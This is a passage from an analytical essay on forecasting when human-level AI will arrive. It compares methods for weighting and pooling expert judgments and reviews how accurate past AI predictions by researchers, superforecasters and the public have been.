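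Averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. A correlation of 0.1 between people's errors could arise if everyone shared an error with a standard deviation of 10 years and also had an individual error with a standard deviation of 30 years, since the shared part would be 100 out of a total variance of 1,000. Averaging a hundred people's estimates shrinks the individual part to 3 years, but the shared part stays at 10.

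Survey respondents can disagree widely and still share a large error. Their forecast dates could span a century and still be centred 20 years too early. To measure how correlated their errors are, a researcher would need the same people's responses to many questions whose answers are known.

The formula can considerably change how much weight each group gets. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of Müller and Bostrom's 72 AGI researchers have a correlation of 0.3 and those of the other 98 respondents have a correlation of 0.1. The AGI researchers then count as about 3 independent people and the others as about 9. If individual errors are equally large in both groups and the two groups' errors are independent of each other, the AGI researchers should get 26% of the weight instead of 42%, their share by headcount.

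### Rules for weighting individuals

A surveyor who wants to do better than counting heads can choose among several rules.

| Rule | What the surveyor needs | Weight for person i |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The answers only | 1/n |
| Self-rated expertise | A rating sᵢ from each person | sᵢ divided by the sum of the ratings |
| Cooke's classical model | Answers to test questions | Proportional to Cᵢ × Iᵢ, or zero if Cᵢ is below a cut-off |
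| Select crowd | A record by which to rank people | 1/k for the best k people, zero for the rest |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Each person's answer, and their guess at how others will answer | None; choose the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share |

**Equal weights** are simple and hard to manipulate, but the result depends on how many people from each group take part and on what the surveyor averages. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single best estimates are very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. His simulations show that an average of such estimates may never stabilize, however many people contribute. ESPAI's mean wait of 784,000 years for full automation is an extreme example.

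Averaging probabilities avoids the problem because no probability can be below 0% or above 100%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200, and the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. When the researchers averaged the experts' full probability distributions and took the middle of the result, they got close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the probabilities.

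**Self-rated expertise** takes only one extra question to measure. If the 7.6% of ESPAI respondents who had thought most about timing each counted five times as much as anyone else, they would have 29% of the weight. But people use rating scales differently, and overconfident people may rate themselves highly. Those who have thought most about HLMI may also have been drawn to it because they already expected it soon, in which case this weighting would increase the effect of selection into the field.

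**Cooke's classical model** replaces self-assessment with a test. The experts answer questions from their field whose true answers the surveyor knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If they judge their uncertainty well, about 90% of the true answers should fall between the low and high values.

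An expert's statistical accuracy, C, is roughly the chance that someone who judged their uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly through bad luck. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of an expert whose 90% ranges miss 7 out of 10 true answers. The chance of a perfect judge doing that badly is about 9 in a million. The other score, I, is higher for narrower ranges, but an expert can't do well just by giving narrow ranges, because C falls steeply when they miss the true answers. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

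Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in those studies passed the test for statistical accuracy. But the test does identify people who do better on other questions. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies, calculating the weights from 80% of the test questions in each and checking them on the remaining 20%. The weighted combination scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49. Its ranges were much narrower, though its statistical accuracy was a little lower (0.43, compared with 0.54). They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. Differences between members were far larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so the best experts had not simply been lucky.

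There are two reasons for caution about weighting experts by their answers to test questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an earlier comparison of 45 studies tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe think that 10 test questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They say that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

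Choosing the cut-off to maximise the score can also put almost all the weight on one or two experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found this in a simulation with 8 experts and 20 test questions, where the resulting forecasts were little or no better on new questions than equally weighted ones. Without the cut-off, the error score was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

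The main difficulty for HLMI is finding suitable test questions. A surveyor could ask AI researchers about next year's benchmark scores or computing costs to learn who judges uncertainty well over a year. Nobody knows whether the same people judge it well over forty years. Test questions also can't assess a forecast of "never", because they need answers that can be known.

**A select crowd** is a less ambitious way to use past results. Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed ranking people by their record and giving equal weight to a handful of the best, such as five. This avoids relying on one person and needs only a rough ranking. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of five people is as accurate as that of 3.6 independent people of the same skill. If the five also make errors half the usual size, which cuts the variance to a quarter, their average is as accurate as that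 of 14 independent people of ordinary skill. The average of a hundred ordinary people with the same correlation is only as accurate as that of 9 independent ones.

Superforecasters are a crowd of this kind, since Philip Tetlock's group selected them by performance from more than 3,000 volunteers. The rule fails if the track record is too short to distinguish skill from luck, or if it comes from a different kind of question. The second problem is the usual objection to relying on superforecasters for HLMI.

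The behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec and colleagues devised the **surprisingly popular answer** method for cases where most people are wrong. It selects the answer that turns out to be more common than people expected. Suppose 65% of people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expected 75% to say so. "No" got 35% instead of the expected 25%, so the method selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works because people who know the answer also know that the mistake is common, while those who make the mistake expect others to agree with them.

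If 4% of respondents said HLMI would "never" arrive and people had expected 2% to say so, the method would select "never" even though 96% had answered otherwise. People with a rare false belief often know that it is rare, so a minority's knowing that it is a minority is useful evidence only when some people know the answer. Nobody yet knows whether HLMI is possible, at least not in the way that people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

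### Linear and logarithmic pools

After choosing the weights, the surveyor still has to combine the probabilities. A linear pool averages them, while a logarithmic pool works with odds. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and person i's probability pᵢ gives odds Oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), the pooled odds are

O = O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂ × … × Oₙ^wₙ.

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of odds that Adamczewski considered for ESPAI.

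One answer of zero therefore makes the pooled estimate zero, as in the earlier example with eight respondents. Giving whoever gave it a tiny weight doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The table shows the pooled estimate when 99 people think HLMI 90% likely to arrive at some date, one sceptic disagrees, and everyone has the same weight.

| Sceptic's probability that HLMI ever arrives | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
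|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 in a million | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 89.1% | 46.8% |
| Zero | 89.1% | 0% |

Few people could explain how they know that something has a probability of 1 in 10^100 rather than 1 in a million, yet giving the smaller number could halve the logarithmic pool. If another person gives 100%, their odds are infinite and the pool can't be calculated.

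The logarithmic pool is still attractive because, if people agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same answer whether a surveyor updates the pooled estimate or pools people's updated estimates. A linear pool can give different answers. Suppose two people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 20% and 80%, and then a new result appears that both consider four times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. With equal weights, either pool starts at 50%, and updating that figure gives 80%. If each person updates first, they give 50% and 94%. The logarithmic pool of those is again 80%, but the linear pool is 72%.

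The pools also treat disagreement about dates differently. If one expert gives a particular decade a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, Colson and Cooke calculate that the arithmetic mean is 0.5 but the geometric mean is only about 0.1. A logarithmic pool then rescales the results to total 100% across all decades, and most of the probability goes to decades that neither expert has nearly ruled out. This is sensible if each expert has good reasons for ruling decades out. For HLMI, where some people answer "never" and others are certain, a linear pool is safer because no single person can rule out an outcome for the whole group.

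### How bias changes the best weight

Suppose that we have one date from specialists and one from outsiders, with independent random errors. Specialists are wrong by b_S years on average and outsiders by b_O, where a negative number means too early. The variances of their random errors are v_S and v_O. If specialists get weight w, the expected squared error of the combined date is

E(w) = [w·b_S + (1 − w)·b_O]² + w²·v_S + (1 − w)²·v_O.

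The first term is the square of the combined bias, and the other two are the random errors. To find the best weight, we differentiate with respect to w, set the result to zero and solve:

w = [v_O + b_O(b_O − b_S)] / [v_S + v_O + (b_S − b_O)²].

If neither group is biased, this reduces to v_O/(v_S + v_O), so the more precise group gets more weight.

In an invented example, specialists' forecasts are on average 15 years too early with a standard error of 5, while outsiders' are 5 years too late with a standard error of 15. The variances are 25 and 225. Someone who ignored bias would give specialists a weight of 225/250, or 0.9. Accounting for bias adds 5 × 20 = 100 to the numerator and 20² = 400 to the denominator, so the best weight is 325/650, or 0.5.

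| Weight on specialists | Average error in years | Expected squared error | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 too early | 250 | 15.8 |
| 0.9 | 13 too early | 191.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 too early | 87.5 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 5 too late | 250 | 15.8 |

The equal mixture is much more accurate than either group alone, because the groups' biases partly cancel and averaging reduces the outsiders' large random error. Surveying more specialists would help very little, because nine tenths of their expected squared error comes from bias.

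In practice nobody knows the biases. Anyone who did would subtract them from the two dates and then use the weight of 0.9, for a typical error of only 4.7 years. But people may have a rough idea of how large the biases could be. If specialists could be off by about 15 years in either direction and outsiders by about 5, we can add the square of each figure to that group's variance. Both totals are then 250, so the best weight is again 0.5, but the typical error is 11.2 years because we can't count on the biases to cancel.

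Outsiders don't always deserve a share of the weight. Suppose specialists' forecasts are 5 years too early and outsiders, like Walsh's readers, are more optimistic, with forecasts 25 years too early. If the random errors are the same as before, the formula gives specialists a weight of 1.12, which means outsiders should get none.

### Deferring to specialists, or widening the pool

One reason to defer to AI researchers is that they know the evidence on present methods far better than anyone else. Outsiders can also verify some of this knowledge by its results, which Goldman considers good evidence of expertise. Someone who couldn't say how to make a machine translate a page or solve a hard mathematics problem can still see that researchers have done it. These successes show skill at building systems, and people with that skill probably know something about which obstacles are likely to be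 overcome.

Outsiders also have biases, and many get their views from the same news reports or from the specialists themselves. Adding a thousand such people to a survey to balance the specialists may add only a few independent opinions, and those may be less accurate. The survey could end up measuring how the press covers AI.

A reader can defer to specialists and still disagree with their survey average. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that if you defer completely to an adviser's judgment, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A reader might know something specialists hadn't considered when they answered a survey, such as who enters the field and who ignores survey invitations. A reader who fully trusts their judgment should then estimate what they would say after considering it, which might well be a later date for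 general intelligence than the published one.

The argument for a wide pool is strongest where specialists share an error, because surveying more of them can't reduce it. Outsiders also find a bias hardest to detect when the whole discipline shares it. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and forecasters may be wrong about HLMI too, but they have different training and evidence, so their errors should overlap less with those of AI researchers. As the example with unknown biases shows, a less precise group can deserve half the weight if the more precise group might have a large bias.

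One reason to weight groups rather than individuals is that a larger group can otherwise dominate the result merely because it has more members. A surveyor could combine the answers within each group and then weight each group by its likely bias and precision.

The right weights also depend on what "never" means. AI researchers should get most of the weight on questions about present methods, and philosophers should get more weight on what is possible in principle. On that second question, readers can also follow the published debate instead of counting votes. No group is obviously expert on whether building general intelligence is beyond human researchers, so a roughly even split between several groups seems reasonable.

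The choice of weights is unlikely to change the conclusion that HLMI will probably arrive eventually. Suppose that specialists give "never" a probability of 4% and outsiders give it 20%. A linear pool gives 5.6% if specialists have a weight of 0.9, and 12% if they have a weight of 0.5. The second figure is about twice the first, but HLMI remains very likely either way. For the pool to reach 50%, outsiders would have to give "never" a probability of 96% if specialists had half the weight, and 55% if specialists had only a tenth. None of the surveys has found a group in which most people answer "never".

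Weights also make only a modest difference to the dates. If we combine the AGI researchers' median of 2040 with a date of 2050 for everyone else in Müller and Bostrom's survey, lowering the AGI researchers' weight from 0.9 to 0.5 moves the combined date from 2041 to 2045. By comparison, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by 69 years in the 2023 ESPAI.

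## How well specialists have forecast AI so far

How much weight specialists deserve depends on how far off their forecasts tend to be, and in which direction. Comparing their old forecasts with what happened would show this. Nobody can do that for HLMI until it arrives, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. Survey researchers have also asked about milestones close enough to check.

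### Predictions since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dates that people had given for AI with roughly human abilities. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, of which these 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

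The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because research on expertise suggests that people judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 gets no such feedback for decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two old jokes about the field. The first is that researchers predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because, of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of its end. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, which lets forecasters sound relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. The data fitted this one better. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) lay 16 to 25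 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

Repeatedly predicting the same interval is a bad sign, because "twenty years away" can't have been right in both 1965 and 2005. But the comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The failed group therefore couldn't include anyone who had said "a hundred years".

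Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how people made their predictions, where 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". This label apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The comparison split predictions by this label. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, therefore appeared on both sides, since they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. The original claim still appears elsewhere, for example in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*.

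Armstrong supplied new figures, which Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but like the medians that AI Impacts took from the same collection, they suggest that the groups differ. The 2012 paper is therefore not good evidence that specialists know no more than anyone else. Many of the predicted dates still lie ahead, so we can't yet tell which group is right.

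Philip Tetlock's long-term study of political forecasting is a better-known reason to doubt experts. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 ESPAI, experts in the study predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation would have. Progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods. AI researchers may be able to use similar trends, even though AI's dependence on scientific breakthroughs might make it seem harder to predict than politics. Citing Tetlock, Armstrong and Sotala add that experts deserve more trust if they stay close to the evidence and don't hold rigidly to a theory.

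### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

Besides HLMI, the 2016 ESPAI covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents gave the usual three dates for when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) checked the tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed one year for a lab to do the work, so he compared the results with what the researchers had expected after 5.5 years. He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

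| Task | Median years to an even chance, as of 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 | Yes |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat humans at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 5 | No |
| Play Atari games well after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | No |
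| Fold laundry as well as humans | 5.5 | No |

Six of the ten completed tasks arrived early, since researchers had expected it to take ten years for them to have an even chance of completion. Four other tasks had not been completed, although researchers had thought them at least 50% likely by then. They had also given AI a 90% chance of succeeding within six years at Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down structures with a catapult. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. However, he could count only public achievements, and a lab might have been able to win at Angry Birds but had no interest in trying.

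He summarised the results with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so as a group they had judged the overall speed of progress about right.

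The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. They scored 0.21, as would someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that was actually achieved (ten out of 32). Levermore shuffled the researchers' forecasts among the tasks at random once and got 0.31. Under his scoring rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers knew something about the order, but not a great deal. His scoring was also a little harsh, because he rounded their probabilities down. For example, if they had given a task a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he counted 10% at 5.5 years.

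People also disagree about which milestones have been reached. *Atari early* treats one of them, beating professional game testers at all Atari games, as reached well before the researchers' date of 2026, but Levermore counted it as not yet reached in 2023. Changing that one judgment would raise the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the score of someone who always says 50%. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been completed.

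The 2022 respondents did worse. In *Through a glass darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) found that they often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. The 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts reports that they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. Levermore judged that it could do so by February 2023, within eight months of the survey's opening. The 2023 respondents moved the date to 2025, which was probably still too late.

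Some of these mistakes may come from the design of the survey. Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016, including any that AI could already do, and asking how many years something will take implies that it hasn't happened yet. Each respondent also answered about only four tasks, which might be far from their own work. A specialist in robot control may know little more than an attentive newspaper reader about how well machines transcribe speech. Still, of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the new surveys and 3 had earlier ones. Some of the later dates were reasonable, as with laundry, but they are hard to defend for tasks that AI has already done.

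### Specialists against superforecasters

The 2016 survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other people would have forecast better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 included both experts and superforecasters. From June to October, 169 participants forecast risks to humanity and related trends, including progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among them. (An earlier summary reverses these numbers, but Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters answered a single question, so there must have been more than 80.) Participants discussed the questions in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

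By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
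| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because they all depend on how quickly large language models improved after 2022, and two of them are about mathematics. We therefore can't multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Together, the results may be little stronger evidence than one result with a ratio of two to four.

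The climate questions weaken the case that experts beat superforecasters on AI because they knew more. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to advance fast enough in these years for the more optimistic forecasts to be closer. The climate experts were different people, so this is only weak evidence.

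Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. That comparison covers every subject, so it doesn't show how the public did on the AI questions.

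Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But predicting no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

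The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already found errors in the same direction. In a test from 2021 to 2023, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The actual results were far into the optimistic tail of their predictions.

In an earlier tournament, from December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.146 on the questions with known outcomes. That is better than the ESPAI researchers' 0.21, but the two groups answered different questions, so the scores don't show that the community forecast better. Many of the Metaculus questions were also still open, and the ones that closed first may have been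 the easiest.

### This year's forecasts

In April and May 2026, LEAP's three groups also forecast how high METR's record for 80% success would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast, with more than seven months to go. An increase of 18 minutes would pass the experts' median, and 24 minutes would pass the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute described the model as "already within the range" of those two groups' predictions.

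The experts' figure implied that the record would double about every seven months. Instead it doubled in under three weeks, because one new model came out. It may not keep rising that fast, since the record can stand still between releases, but all three groups will probably prove too cautious. Their forecasts were also nearly the same, so on this question it would hardly matter whether a reader trusted specialists or superforecasters.

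The direction of error has changed over time. The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had human-level AI arriving too soon. In 2016 researchers predicted some tasks too early and others too late, and since 2021 both specialists and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Adding a few years to every forecast to correct for the early failures would have made the recent forecasts worse, and subtracting a few years now could make future ones worse.

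### Different answers to the same question

A forecast can't be very reliable if it changes with the way the question is asked. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median of 40. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median was 30%. Levermore found the same effect for a much smaller milestone, AI writing a top-forty song. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, respondents said ten years, but when asked for the probability within ten years, they said 27.5%.

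The surveyors assigned the two versions of the question at random, so differences of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap. In 2023, the two versions gave 17 and 34 years, so at least one answer must be wrong by 8.5 years or more, whatever the true date is. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also found that the question's framing affected forecasts of HLMI.

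This effect of the question's wording also makes Levermore's result harder to interpret. He scored only the respondents who had named years, because the shortest period in the other version, ten years, had not passed by 2023. If the other respondents expected the wait for each task to be even 1.2 times as long, his calculations suggest a score of about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have got the overall pace right as much because of the version of the question as because of the researchers' judgment. But the effect is less consistent for small milestones. Of ten that Levermore checked, five had later forecasts in the version with fixed years, three had the same forecasts and two had earlier ones. Those ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, so someone could now score them directly.

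Grace and colleagues tried a third approach in 2023. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the combined forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation of labour. The agreement isn't strong evidence for the HLMI forecast, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

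The XPT had a similar problem with definitions. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, and the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of it by 2070. The second definition is more demanding, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the first question, compared with 78 for the second, so the answers don't strictly conflict. But each answer alone would give quite a different impression of what superforecasters believe.

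The answers still have some value. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so opinion did move. But because wording can shift a date by 17 years, it is pointless to argue over whether specialists expect HLMI in 2045 or 2050.

### From short forecasts to "never"

In the XPT, the people who had been right about benchmarks didn't agree about the distant future. The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Skill at short forecasts might still carry over to long ones, but choosing the most accurate people doesn't help if they disagree with one another as much as everyone else does. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are good over the long term.

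The two kinds of question may also call for different knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can often predict the first kind fairly well but rarely try to predict the second. Mathematicians, for example, seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture. If a benchmark score rises mainly because companies spend more on computing and engineering, forecasting it well tests someone's understanding of grind. A person who says "never" may expect that progress but believe that general intelligence needs an insight nobody will have.

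Underestimating progress on benchmarks is a reason not to be very confident that HLMI is far off. Forecasters who gave single-digit probabilities to results that came within three years should be less sure of what can't happen within twenty. How strongly this counts against the view that HLMI will never arrive depends on what the sceptic expected of the benchmarks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. Benchmark scores then rise faster than expected. This person thinks the rise had a 40% chance if HLMI will arrive by 2050, but only a 10% chance if it will arrive later. The next table shows the updated probabilities for two kinds of sceptic. One thinks machines will never do general work because they will get stuck on hard tests. If that is right, the rise had only a 10%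 chance. The other thinks machines will keep passing tests and still lack general intelligence, in which case the rise had a 40% chance.

| | Before the results | If "never" meant getting stuck on tests | If "never" allowed for passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2050 | 30% | 63% | 48% |
| HLMI later | 50% | 26% | 20% |
| Never | 20% | 11% | 32% |

The chance of HLMI by 2050 rises a great deal in both cases. The chance of "never" falls by about half in the first case but rises in the second, because the sceptics in the second case predicted the results as well as the optimists did. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems is mostly the second kind of scepticism, since it doesn't forecast a score on MATH. Some of their remarks about what machines can't do were of the first kind, and those have fared badly.

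The probability of "never" can be updated, but a Brier score needs an outcome, and nothing can confirm a "never". If HLMI arrives, a person who gave "never" 96% gets a terrible score of 0.92. If it never arrives, they deserve a good score of 0.0016, but there is no year in which anyone can award it.

The next large batch of XPT questions will close in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the chance of this at 1% and the median domain expert at 9%, although only five domain experts answered. If he does affirm it, both groups will score badly, the superforecasters more so. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score slightly better, but the claim that AGI will never exist will remain untested. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that he, or whoever judges in his place, will have affirmed it by 2100, and the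 domain experts gave 87%.
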